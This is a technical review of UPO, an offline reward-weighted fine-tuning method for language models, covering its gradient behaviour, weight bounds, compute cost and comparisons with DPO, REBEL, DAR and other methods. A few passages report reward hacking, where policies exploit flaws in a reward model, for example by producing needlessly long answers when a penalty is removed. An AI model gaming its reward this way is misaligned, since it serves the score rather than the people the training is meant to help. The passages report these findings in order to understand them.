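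Most of DRO-V's gradient came from the penalty that pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. The gradient norm was 257 with the penalty at full strength, 131 at half strength and 21 with no penalty. The penalty multiplies ∇log π by the response's log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. If each token of a 200-token response is 5% more likely than under the reference policy, the log-ratio is about 10, while the auxiliary reward never exceeds 1.

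A large gradient doesn't necessarily cause a large update. All the runs used gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient with a norm above 10 so that its norm is 10, and the RMSprop optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. DRO-V usually performed reasonably with this setup. UPO's gradient norm peaked at about 20, so its gradients were also clipped at least occasionally.

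A small gradient norm doesn't prevent failure either. aoPPO produced NaNs even though its maximum norm was about 5, the lowest of the three methods with a reported maximum. Importance weights could explain how the NaNs arose despite the small norm. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of a log-ratio above 88 is infinite, and a 500-token response exceeds that threshold if its tokens become 20% more likely on average. PPO's clip then sets the gradient to zero, the software multiplies this zero by the infinite weight, and the result is NaN. The norm can look normal until the step where this happens. UPO's likelihood term has no importance weights, so it can't fail this way.

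Smooth training also doesn't guarantee a good model. The Pythia models trained with KTO and DPO showed no explosions in loss or gradient norm, but their answers were typically more than five times too long. On Pythia-6.9B, KTO lowered the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 24.5% after SFT to 11.7%.

### How many settings the UPO team tried

Badrinath and colleagues describe UPO as comparatively insensitive to its settings. They tried γ at 0.3 and 0.5 and α at 0.5, 0.85 and 1, changing one at a time, which makes four different configurations. All four used LLaMA-13B and the same learning rate. None diverged, and the results were close:

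| Setting | GPT-4 win rate | Safety violations, most unsafe tenth of prompts | Readability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 (default) | 44.4% | 23.8% | 0.51 |
| γ = 0.3 | 43.0% | 20.1% | 0.46 |
| α = 0.85 | 44.8% | 24.1% | 0.46 |
| α = 1 | 43.1% | 23.3% | 0.50 |

The margins of error are four to five percentage points for the two percentages and 0.05 for readability, so all the differences could be due to chance. Four configurations are enough to show that a developer does not need to choose one exact value, but too few to find where the method stops working.

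The published settings are ambiguous, and how demanding the test was depends on which reading is correct. If the weight exponent is α/β with β = 0.1, raising α to 1 doubles the exponent to 10 and raises the largest possible weight from 148 to about 22,000. If the code instead multiplied the advantage by α alone, the largest possible weight was only 2.7, and training was very unlikely to fail.

They also trained LLaMA-13B with many different weights on safety and readability, and again no run diverged. But the two reward weights always added up to one, so the combined reward stayed between 0 and 1 and the upper limit on the likelihood weights never changed. The run with random rewards, described earlier, was a harder test of stability because it spread the likelihood weights widely and at random, and it also finished normally.

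### What keeps the weights small

UPO does not clip its exponential weights because its rewards limit them. The auxiliary reward is at most 1. If the value head's estimate is at least 0, the advantage is also at most 1, and at an exponent of 5 no weight exceeds e⁵, or about 148. An untrained value head could output a negative estimate and raise this limit, which is one reason to leave out the likelihood term for the first 100 steps.

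Most weights in the main experiments were probably close to 1, since unsafe responses were rare. A weight is large only when the prompt has a low expected reward and the response scores well, such as a polite refusal to a prompt whose recorded answers are mostly insulting.

The clipping therefore happens in the reward instead of the loss. The readability formula limits scores to between 0 and 1. Without those limits, a text at grade 20 would score −2.2 and one at grade 0 would score 1.8. In another experiment, Badrinath and colleagues tried an extra reward for short answers, which also lies between 0 and 1. A learned reward model usually has no such limits, and its scores can differ by several points.

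The effect of a wider range is easy to calculate if the advantages follow a normal distribution. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would average out noise as well as the weighted ones do. At an exponent of 5 and a standard deviation of s, it is a fraction exp(−25s²) of a large dataset:

| Standard deviation of the advantage | Weight at two standard deviations above zero | Effective share of the data |
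|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 22,026 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

For the random rewards, which were uniform between 0 and 1, the share is 39%. If the standard deviation were 1, one response would supply most of the likelihood term's gradient in a typical batch. Gradient clipping would keep the update finite, but the policy would learn almost nothing from the other responses, and the preference loss would have little effect on that batch's update. In fp16, where the largest value is 65,504, the weight overflows once the advantage exceeds 2.2.

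Peng and colleagues designed advantage-weighted regression for control tasks whose rewards can have any scale, so they capped its weights at a fixed maximum. With an exponent of 5 and a maximum of 20, for example, the cap takes effect at an advantage of 0.6. Responses with advantages of 0.6 and 3 then count equally, so the policy no longer learns which is better. A developer who wants to use an unbounded reward with UPO could add such a cap, lower the exponent or compress the scores into a fixed range. All three discard some information about the best responses, but the last two preserve their ranking.

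### UPO's own cost

On the smallest Pythia model, the computation that UPO shares with KTO took 0.03 seconds per training example, and UPO's additions took 0.00012 seconds, or 0.4% of that. On LLaMA-13B, the shared computation took 0.18 seconds and the additions took 0.00015 seconds, or less than 0.1%. The time for the additions hardly grows with model size because the value head is small and the likelihood term reuses log-probabilities already computed for KTO. These timings cover the two extra losses but not the scoring of responses with toxic-bert and textstat, which a developer can do once before training.

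The other offline RL methods needed more time or memory. On LLaMA-13B, aoPPO added 0.28 seconds per example, more than the shared computation took, because it runs an extra forward pass through a language model. But it used the least memory, at 30.8 GB per GPU, compared with 34.1 GB for UPO and 38.8 GB for DRO-V. DRO-V's added time was of the same order as UPO's.

### The 26-day estimate for RLHF

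Badrinath and colleagues did not run any on-policy methods. They estimated the sampling time from runs in which LLaMA-13B or a larger model took between 40 minutes and 2.5 hours to generate 512 responses on eight A100 GPUs. At the faster speed, a batch of 32 responses takes 2.5 minutes, so 15,000 batches take 26 days. At the slower speed, they would take 98 days. Neither figure includes the time for training updates.

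Offline training on the same number of examples (15,000 batches of 32, or 480,000) takes 24 hours at 0.18 seconds per example, which matches the time the team reports for LLaMA-13B. The estimate therefore implies that generation would take 96% of an on-policy run.

That generation speed looks well below what the hardware allows. A language model writes one token at a time and reads all its weights from GPU memory for each one, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed. At two bytes per weight, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB, which an A100 reads in roughly 15 milliseconds, so a 500-token reply takes at least 7.5 seconds. Since each GPU can extend several replies during the same read, eight GPUs could finish a batch of 32 replies in about that time and 15,000 batches in about 31 hours. Long prompts and software overhead would add to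 this, but a few days seems more realistic than a month.

Measurements on current systems give a wide range for generation's share of the work. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% of training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four A40 GPUs. It used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that generates several responses to each prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline, so it needs no value network. *SortedRL* puts the share at up to 70% of computing resources when responses can run to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) found even higher shares for two reasoning models. If everything except generation costs as much as offline training, a share s makes on-policy training 1/(1 − s) times as expensive:

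| Measurement | Share spent on generation | Implied cost relative to offline training |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, 1.5-billion-parameter model | at least 50% | at least 2 times |
| *SortedRL*, up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% | up to 3.3 times |
| *History Rhymes*, code model, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 6 times |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics model, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 11 times |
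| *History Rhymes*, up to 32,000 tokens or longer | over 95% | over 20 times |

The 26-day estimate thus assumes a share for chat replies that *History Rhymes* observed only with response limits of 32,000 tokens or more. The replies in UPO's datasets are far shorter, so the lower rows of the table have little relevance to a chatbot for schoolchildren, but they do apply to a developer who wants to add an auxiliary reward to a reasoning model.

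Sampling slows synchronous training partly because the next update can't start until the longest response in the batch is complete. *RollPacker* (2025) describes how a few very long responses leave most GPUs idle. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that standard on-policy training also typically discards its responses after the update. SFT and the offline preference methods avoid both problems because their data are fixed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) surveys ways to make generation more efficient and calls it a bottleneck that SFT doesn't have.

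### Equal compute

Badrinath and colleagues give a second argument for leaving out on-policy methods. A developer who saves money by training offline can spend it on a larger model, so a fair comparison should fix the computing budget rather than the model size. They support this with results from REBEL, the regression method described earlier.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, run the regression on-policy. In each round the current policy writes two new responses per prompt and a reward model scores them. PPO keeps four large models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic), and REBEL dispenses with the critic. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones:

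| Model size | SFT | Offline DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9% | 42.7% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2% | 53.7% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.1% |

(The PPO result for the largest model comes from another team's work.)

Badrinath and colleagues report that REBEL needs a little over three times as much compute as DPO, and that Pythia-6.9B took three to four times as long to train as Pythia-1.4B in their runs. DPO on the 6.9B model should therefore need about as much compute as REBEL on the 1.4B model, but DPO wins 68.4% of comparisons while REBEL wins 55.1%. They conclude that DPO is significantly better than any on-policy method that uses similar compute.

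The conclusion doesn't hold for the middle size. REBEL with 2.8 billion parameters has a win rate of 70.2%, slightly higher than DPO with 6.9 billion. Using timings from the UPO paper, REBEL takes three times the 0.04 seconds per example for Pythia-2.8B, or 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.13 for DPO on Pythia-6.9B. If compute instead rises in proportion to parameters, REBEL needs about 20% more. The difference between the two win rates is not significant given their standard deviations across training runs, so the methods tie at roughly equal compute. REBEL also needs a trained reward model, which adds to its compute, but its policy has less than half as many parameters, which saves money on every answer after training.

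The threefold difference in compute is also much smaller than the 26-day estimate implies, which is that on-policy training takes more than 26 times as much compute as offline training. Both figures can be right for their own settings, since summaries of Reddit posts are short and the UPO team's generation was slow. A developer comparing the methods at equal compute therefore needs a ratio that fits their own task and software. Offline training would be hard to beat at a ratio of 26, but it has no clear advantage at a ratio of three, where a developer whose model size is fixed gets better summaries from REBEL or PPO.

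The reward model's scores did not match GPT-4's judgments. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, offline DPO and PPO scored almost the same, at 2.40 and 2.37, although GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries much more often. DPO had also drifted more than twice as far from the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 64 compared with 27 for PPO.

### What fresh samples buy

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the samples need to be, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the generating copy receives the new weights every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and semi-online when s is larger. In the offline case, the generating copy never changes.

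They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checks the answer, and for chat, where a reward model scores each response. For DPO, they built pairs from correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, and from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in chat. They tested the mathematics models on MATH500 and the chat models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers, here GPT-4o:

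| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Most of the gain doesn't require new responses at every step. In mathematics, even an interval of 100 steps (s = 100) gave 58.9, level with fully online training, although Lanchantin and colleagues found this interval too unstable in chat. Semi-online training is easier to run in parallel because one copy of the model can generate all the responses for an interval while the other trains. The experiments used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation.

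All these methods trained the model on its own responses, including offline DPO, which used samples from the starting model. UPO's data came from other models and from people, so the gap between UPO and online training could be larger or smaller than the gap for offline DPO. The chat results also depend on a reward model that overrates long answers. Responses grew longer during online training, so the team adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

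An auxiliary reward would carry the same risk. A model trained on-policy can find any kind of text that textstat or toxic-bert scores too highly and produce more of it, whereas UPO can favour such text only if the dataset already contains it or something similar. Training online on one reward can also damage other abilities. The model trained only on chat fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on MATH500. A model trained on both kinds of prompt reached 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, so on-policy training can handle several goals if the developer rewards each of them.

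In one of the team's side experiments, adding the log-likelihood of the chosen response to online and semi-online DPO didn't help in mathematics, because the probability of chosen responses wasn't falling much anyway. UPO's likelihood term may therefore help less in online training than in offline training. In another, dividing the added log-likelihood by response length favoured shorter responses, as the same division does in UPO's code.

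Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that prevents full-sized steps when the gradient is close to zero. DPO's stability therefore depends partly on optimiser settings. In mathematics, the randomness of the model's next-token choices also fell steeply in the online and semi-online runs. A policy that has lost this variety generates similar responses, so later training has less to compare.

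How much repeated sampling helps also varies with the setup. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each prompt and kept the best and worst according to a reward model. One round of DPO on these pairs raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9% to 44.9%. REBEL, which used the same pairs and the difference between their scores, reached 48.3%. Two more rounds with new samples raised REBEL's win rate to 49.7%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a single round of sampling before training, which would also remove UPO's mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy.

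### The contribution of a separate reward model

Unlike offline DPO, on-policy methods that learn from preferences also usually train an explicit reward model first. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separated the effect of this reward model from the effect of sampling. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogue pairs with a large reward model, treated its scores as the true preferences, and gave the same labels to offline DPO and an iterative version. Iterative DPO trains a smaller preference model on the labels, uses it to pick the best and worst of the policy's new responses, and repeats the process three times.

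The smaller preference model predicted the true preferences more accurately than the reward implied by DPO's policy, although both started from the same SFT model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the preference model couldn't. Their method, DP3O, uses the preference model without sampling. If the model estimates that people would choose a response 73% of the time, DP3O trains the policy partly towards 73% instead of entirely towards the recorded choice. It also gives pairs with a single label a finite optimum, which they don't have under plain DPO.

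| Method (2.8-billion-parameter Pythia) | Average win rate | Win rate against chosen responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closes only half of the gap to iterative DPO in the average win rate, which combines comparisons with the SFT model and with the chosen responses, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. The other half presumably comes from iterative DPO's new responses. Iterative DPO again used about three times as much compute as offline DPO.

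Sampling lowered win rates when the labels were poor. After Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, offline DPO averaged a win rate of 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell to 11.3% because it kept training on the preference model's mistakes. A programmed auxiliary reward has no labelling noise of this kind, although it can still measure the wrong thing. UPO could use DP3O's loss as its preference loss to keep the benefit of an explicit preference model without generating any text.

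### When each sample costs money

For some systems, sampling responses incurs fees on top of the cost of GPU time. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that answers questions by searching the web. In a trial of GRPO, each update took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees. They instead trained the agent offline, using SFT on 33,000 recorded searches followed by DPO on 21,000 pairs. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard web searches in Chinese, the agent scored 24.2 after SFT and 26.6 after DPO, slightly above the 25.5 scored by WebSailor-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

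The comparison also includes evidence for online training. RL raised another agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1 on the same test, though it lowered a third, DeepDive-9B, from 15.7 to 15.1. Offline training also required searches to record the examples. The tasks took an average of 11.2 tool calls, so 33,000 recordings represent roughly 370,000 calls. However, a developer makes these calls only once and can reuse the recordings in every later run.

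The table below compares the basic methods with UPO, assuming that RLHF uses PPO and UPO uses KTO. For DPO and UPO, a developer can remove the reference policy from memory by computing its log-probabilities in advance.

| | SFT | DPO | UPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New responses during training | None | None | None | For every round of updates |
| Large models in memory | Policy | Policy and reference policy | Policy and reference policy | Policy, reference policy, reward model and critic |
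| Extra networks to train | None | None | Small value head | Reward model and critic |
| Known failures | Copies weaknesses in the examples | Overlong answers on Pythia; sudden divergence in some setups | A few responses dominate if rewards are unbounded; imitates some poor responses | Exploits errors in the reward model; results depend heavily on implementation details |

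## Evidence from the same idea in other systems

As of October 2026, no one outside Pinterest appears to have published a test of UPO. (Song and colleagues and Bose and colleagues tested different algorithms that share its original name.) The direct evidence for UPO therefore comes only from Badrinath and colleagues, who averaged their results over five Pythia and LLaMA models:

| Method | GPT-4 win rate | Safety violations | Readability reward |
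|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| Conditional SFT | 29.8% | 36.6% | 0.47 |
| Offline PPO, preferences only | 31.7% | 36.6% | 0.40 |
| aoPPO | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.41 |
| DRO-V | 29.6% | 39.2% | 0.47 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| A-LoL | 10.9% | 67.7% | 0.39 |

The safety column covers the most unsafe tenth of the test prompts. It gives the share of toxic-bert's six categories in which the model's response scored worse than the dataset's chosen response. The margins of error are at most 1.8 points for win rates, 2.3 points for safety and 0.02 for readability.

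UPO beats KTO, the method it extends, by 12 points, but KTO also loses to SFT by 9 points, largely because its answers on Pythia are too long. SFT is a more useful baseline because it resembles UPO's likelihood term with every weight set to 1. UPO has a slightly higher win rate than SFT and clearly fewer safety violations, while the difference in readability could be due to chance. This is roughly the expected pattern, since the default reward gives safety 19 times the weight of readability. However, UPO also contains KTO's loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood weights.

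Most other studies of weighted likelihood use no preference loss, so they provide evidence about UPO's second term but little about how well it combines with the first.

### Control tasks

Peng and colleagues tested AWR mainly on simulated bodies that learn to run, hop or walk from both new and old trials. AWR did far better than reward-weighted regression, which barely learned some of the tasks. On several bodies it came close to soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time, but it scored much lower on the humanoid. In the main AWAC experiments, a simulated hand learned to turn a pen, open a door and move a ball. Training started from demonstrations and continued with practice. AWAC learned faster than the methods Nair and colleagues compared it with.

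Those comparisons were between complete algorithms, which differ in many ways besides the weights. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park and colleagues kept the datasets and value-learning methods the same and changed only the step that turns a learned value into a policy. They compared three methods for this step: AWR's exponential weighting; DDPG+BC, which shifts the policy toward actions with higher critic estimates while penalizing departures from the recorded actions; and drawing several actions from an imitation policy, then picking the one with the highest estimate. DDPG+BC usually did better than AWR, often by a lot, and Park and colleagues advise against using weighted imitation for this step.

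The paper gives two reasons. The first is that AWR can only redistribute probability among recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can move a little beyond them. The second is that AWR tends to overfit, because a few examples with large weights dominate training. Both problems apply to UPO, although its bounded rewards make the overfitting milder.

DDPG+BC has no simple equivalent for text. It uses the critic's derivative to adjust continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint. Words are discrete and cannot be adjusted by small amounts, and textstat has no derivative. The third option works for text, since a developer can generate several responses and keep the one that scores best, but it requires sampling, which UPO is designed to avoid.

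Robotics researchers still use exponential weights on recorded data. Kondoh and colleagues trained CounterAlign with a learned reward, built partly by pairing demonstrations with the wrong instructions. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the scene or the task. When object positions changed, its average success rate was 41%, compared with 27% for π0.5, a strong model trained by imitation. When the task changed, the rates were 41% and 25%, but with changed objects CounterAlign did slightly worse (81% against 86%). The gains reflect the new reward as well as the weights. In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a loss closer in form to UPO's. It adds capped exponential weights to plain imitation of successful demonstrations, and they report better results than imitation alone without any new trials.

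### Language models before 2025

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues had already pretrained language models on programmed rewards. They scored text with a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style. They used fixed data, models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and no preference loss. Besides ordinary likelihood, they tried five objectives: filtering out bad text, lowering its likelihood, reward-weighted regression, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), and conditional training.

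Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, depending on its score. After training, the developer supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from it. Korbak and colleagues found that this gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and retaining general ability, and recommended it over both weighted methods. It also deals with a weakness of exponential weights, since the model can learn from bad text without producing it when given the "good" marker.

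The UPO experiments included a fine-tuning version of this method, listed in the table above as conditional SFT. It had more safety violations than UPO (36.6% against 28.2%), but Badrinath and colleagues trained it only on preference labels, while UPO also used the safety scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether a safety score works better through markers or through weights. A developer could test this with little effort by choosing the markers according to the auxiliary reward.

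In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), Zhu and colleagues tested AWR on fresh responses scored by a reward model. They compared it with PPO and their own method, APA, which also had no separate preference loss. APA uses a squared error to move each log-probability to its initial value plus an amount proportional to the advantage, so, like DRO-V, it can lower a response's probability as well as raise it. APA reached higher rewards than PPO and AWR in the same number of steps, which is evidence for signed updates when the samples are fresh.

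### Weighted fine-tuning in 2025

Several teams returned to weighted likelihood in 2025, with different kinds of weight and no separate preference loss.

*Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du and colleagues, 2025) has the derivation closest to UPO's. It starts from the RLHF optimum, minimises the forward KL divergence to it, and arrives at SFT with exponential weights. A reward model scores a fixed set of training responses. Du and colleagues report that the method matches or exceeds DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model represents human preferences, so one weighted loss replaces UPO's two. A developer could add a readability score to that reward and would then not need KTO.

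In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to ask useful questions before answering. They generated and scored the conversations in advance, then weighted each one by its reward rather than by an exponential of it. A second version standardises the rewards first, which makes the weights of below-average conversations negative. They report higher rewards and better language quality than with SFT or DPO, so signed weights can work on a fixed dataset, at least over limited training, even though a loss with negative weights has no minimum.

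Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on only the successful examples maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, and that the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. Their method tightens the bound with importance weights. A model trained this way on a fixed set of reasoning examples scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the method improved on plain SFT. That score is 20 of 30 problems, so its standard error is almost nine points. The method also reintroduces the probability ratios that UPO avoids, and it has to limit them so that a few examples don't dominate.

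### Fresh samples with a reference weight

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of exponential weights on chat models in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, where they call their method Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), by mostly the same researchers, also called its method DAR. The earlier method also used fresh responses scored by another language model for training, and the paper reported better results than online preference learning and online RLHF. The two papers are best counted as one line of evidence.

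In each round of DAR, the current policy π_t writes several responses to a prompt. A judge model or a reward model scores them, and a response's advantage is its score minus the mean score for the prompt. The objective has two KL penalties, one for moving away from the starting model π₀ and one for moving away from the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\big]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

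Here α divides the penalty between the two, so it has a different meaning from UPO's α. The optimum is proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β). Fitting it by forward KL with responses from π_t gives a weighted likelihood, in which the weight on each response is

$$w(x,y)=\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The first factor is a partial version of the correction π_ref/μ that UPO leaves out. DAR can include it because its data come from π_t, whose probabilities the software can compute.

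Written as a single exponential, the weight is

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)-\alpha\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}}{\beta}\right),$$

and the numerator is the usual penalised reward of RLHF with a penalty of strength αβ. So β limits how far the policy moves in one round, and αβ limits how far it can move in total. If the scale of the advantages stayed the same and every round fitted its target exactly, training would settle at the RLHF optimum for a penalty of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two values from He and colleagues' tests, that penalty is only 0.005. With α = 0 there is no limit on the total movement. In that setting He and colleagues saw reward hacking: answers became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end marker.

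#### How graded the weights are

DAR divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch and caps the weights. A cap of 20 worked best, the same value Peng and colleagues had used for AWR. At β = 0.05, and with the first factor equal to 1, a response reaches this cap when it is only 0.15 standard deviations above average. A response 0.15 standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0.05. If the advantages are normally distributed, about 44% of responses get a weight of 20, another 44% get less than 0.05, and 12% are in between.

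At that setting, DAR is therefore close to SFT on the better half of the model's own responses. A response that barely clears the threshold counts as much as an outstanding one. The first factor moves the threshold without making it much softer. For a response whose log-probability has risen by 30 since the start, the cap takes effect at 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.15. This filtering would also explain why DAR worked about equally well for different values of β, since changing β has little effect on the filter.

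UPO's weights change much more gradually than DAR's. If the standard deviation of UPO's advantages is 0.1, a weight exponent of 5 multiplies the weight by 1.65 for each standard deviation, whereas DAR's uncapped weight is multiplied by exp(20). So DAR's success doesn't show that the fine gradations in UPO's scores help training.

#### Results

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks, with feedback from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the responses with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates of each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs. (RLOO is a simple policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt.)

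| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Offline SimPO | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

DAR leads GRPO by 7.3 points on average, and about 70% of that lead comes from the summaries. On harmlessness, the task most like UPO's safety goal, the two methods perform about equally. A second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-32B giving the feedback and GPT-5.1 judging the results. DAR averaged 82.6%, compared with 76.7% for RLOO, the best baseline. On harmlessness, DAR scored 81.3% and GRPO 79.6%, a difference that is again within the uncertainty.

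The gains were smaller when training started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. With a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR won 54.2% of length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons against the starting model, RLOO 52.3% and GRPO 50.5%. Repeatedly fine-tuning on the best of several responses gave 49.8%, no better than the starting model. That baseline also imitates only good samples, so selecting them can't fully explain DAR's gains. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DAR's answers averaged 1,358 in length, close to the starting model's 1,340, while GRPO's grew to 1,559.

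#### Where the gain comes from

Some of DAR's advantage comes from the second KL penalty, not from the exponential weights. He et al. added the same pair of penalties to PPO and tested it on helpfulness. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time, and PPO with both penalties and its usual clipping beat it 90.4% of the time. DAR's 93.2% win rate comes from a different judge, but ordinary PPO scored about 81% with both judges. The extra penalty therefore seems to account for about three quarters of DAR's lead over PPO on this task.

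DAO optimises the two-penalty objective by standard RL instead of weighted regression. Its reward collapsed during training, while DAR's did not. PPO with both penalties varied more between runs than DAR. These comparisons, on helpfulness and summaries, are the best evidence that the regression itself makes training more stable.

Their argument that DAR earns more reward than its competitors for the same KL divergence is weaker. It relies on a plot of reward against divergence, but for DAR they plot the mixed penalty, which is α times the divergence from the starting model plus 1 − α times the divergence from the current policy. Suppose α is 0.1 and a policy has a divergence of 30 from the starting model and 0.1 from the current policy. The policy would appear at about 3.1 if it were plotted as DAR is, but at 30 if it were measured against the starting model alone. The plot therefore can't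 show that DAR stays closer to the starting model for a given reward.

He and colleagues report that DAR works even with a single response per prompt, a smaller result that is hard to interpret. Under the printed formula, that response's advantage would always be zero because its own score is the mean, so the run must have used a different baseline.

### Positive weights on fresh samples

DAR's weights are always positive, like UPO's, but this matters much less when the current policy generates the responses. The average of ∇log π over such responses is zero, since no change to the policy can raise every probability at once. Subtracting the same number from every weight therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, so only the differences between weights affect it.

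Suppose the policy currently gives the three readability responses from the earlier example probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Their exponential weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.135, and the average weighted by probability is 2.02. Subtracting this average gives +5.37, −1.02 and −1.88. An update on fresh samples therefore acts like a signed one even though all the weights are positive. On average, it pushes the policy away from both the hardest response and the middle one, whose advantage is zero.

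DAR takes one gradient step per batch of new responses, so this applies to it directly. It doesn't apply to UPO, because the average of ∇log π over text the policy didn't generate isn't zero, so part of UPO's gradient pulls the policy towards the dataset whatever the scores are.

The equivalence holds for averages, but training uses finite batches, where leaving the mean weight in place adds noise. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline for this reason. However, DAR's cap keeps every weight between 0 and 20, so a single extreme score can't produce a huge update. This may partly explain why DAR was stable and DAO was not, although He and colleagues credit the change from RL to regression.

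Results from Advantage Weighted Matching, the image-generation method with signed weights, seem to support using such weights. Xue and colleagues report that it scored 0.98 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 0.95 for the earlier method Flow-GRPO. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it needed about 19 times less computation to match Flow-GRPO at rendering text and 35 times less to match its score on a model of human preferences. With FLUX, another image generator, the reductions were 8.5-fold and 6.8-fold.

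But Flow-GRPO also uses signed advantages and fresh samples. It differs from Xue and colleagues' method in what the image model learns to predict. Image generators of this type remove noise from a picture in many steps. Flow-GRPO computes a likelihood for each step, with the slightly less noisy picture as the target, while Xue and colleagues use the clean image. They prove that the two targets have the same optimum, apart from errors due to the finite number of steps, but that Flow-GRPO's gives noisier gradients. The speed-up therefore supports keeping the pretraining loss and weighting it, as UPO does with log-likelihood, but it doesn't show whether the weights should be signed or exponential.

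### Comparison with UPO's results

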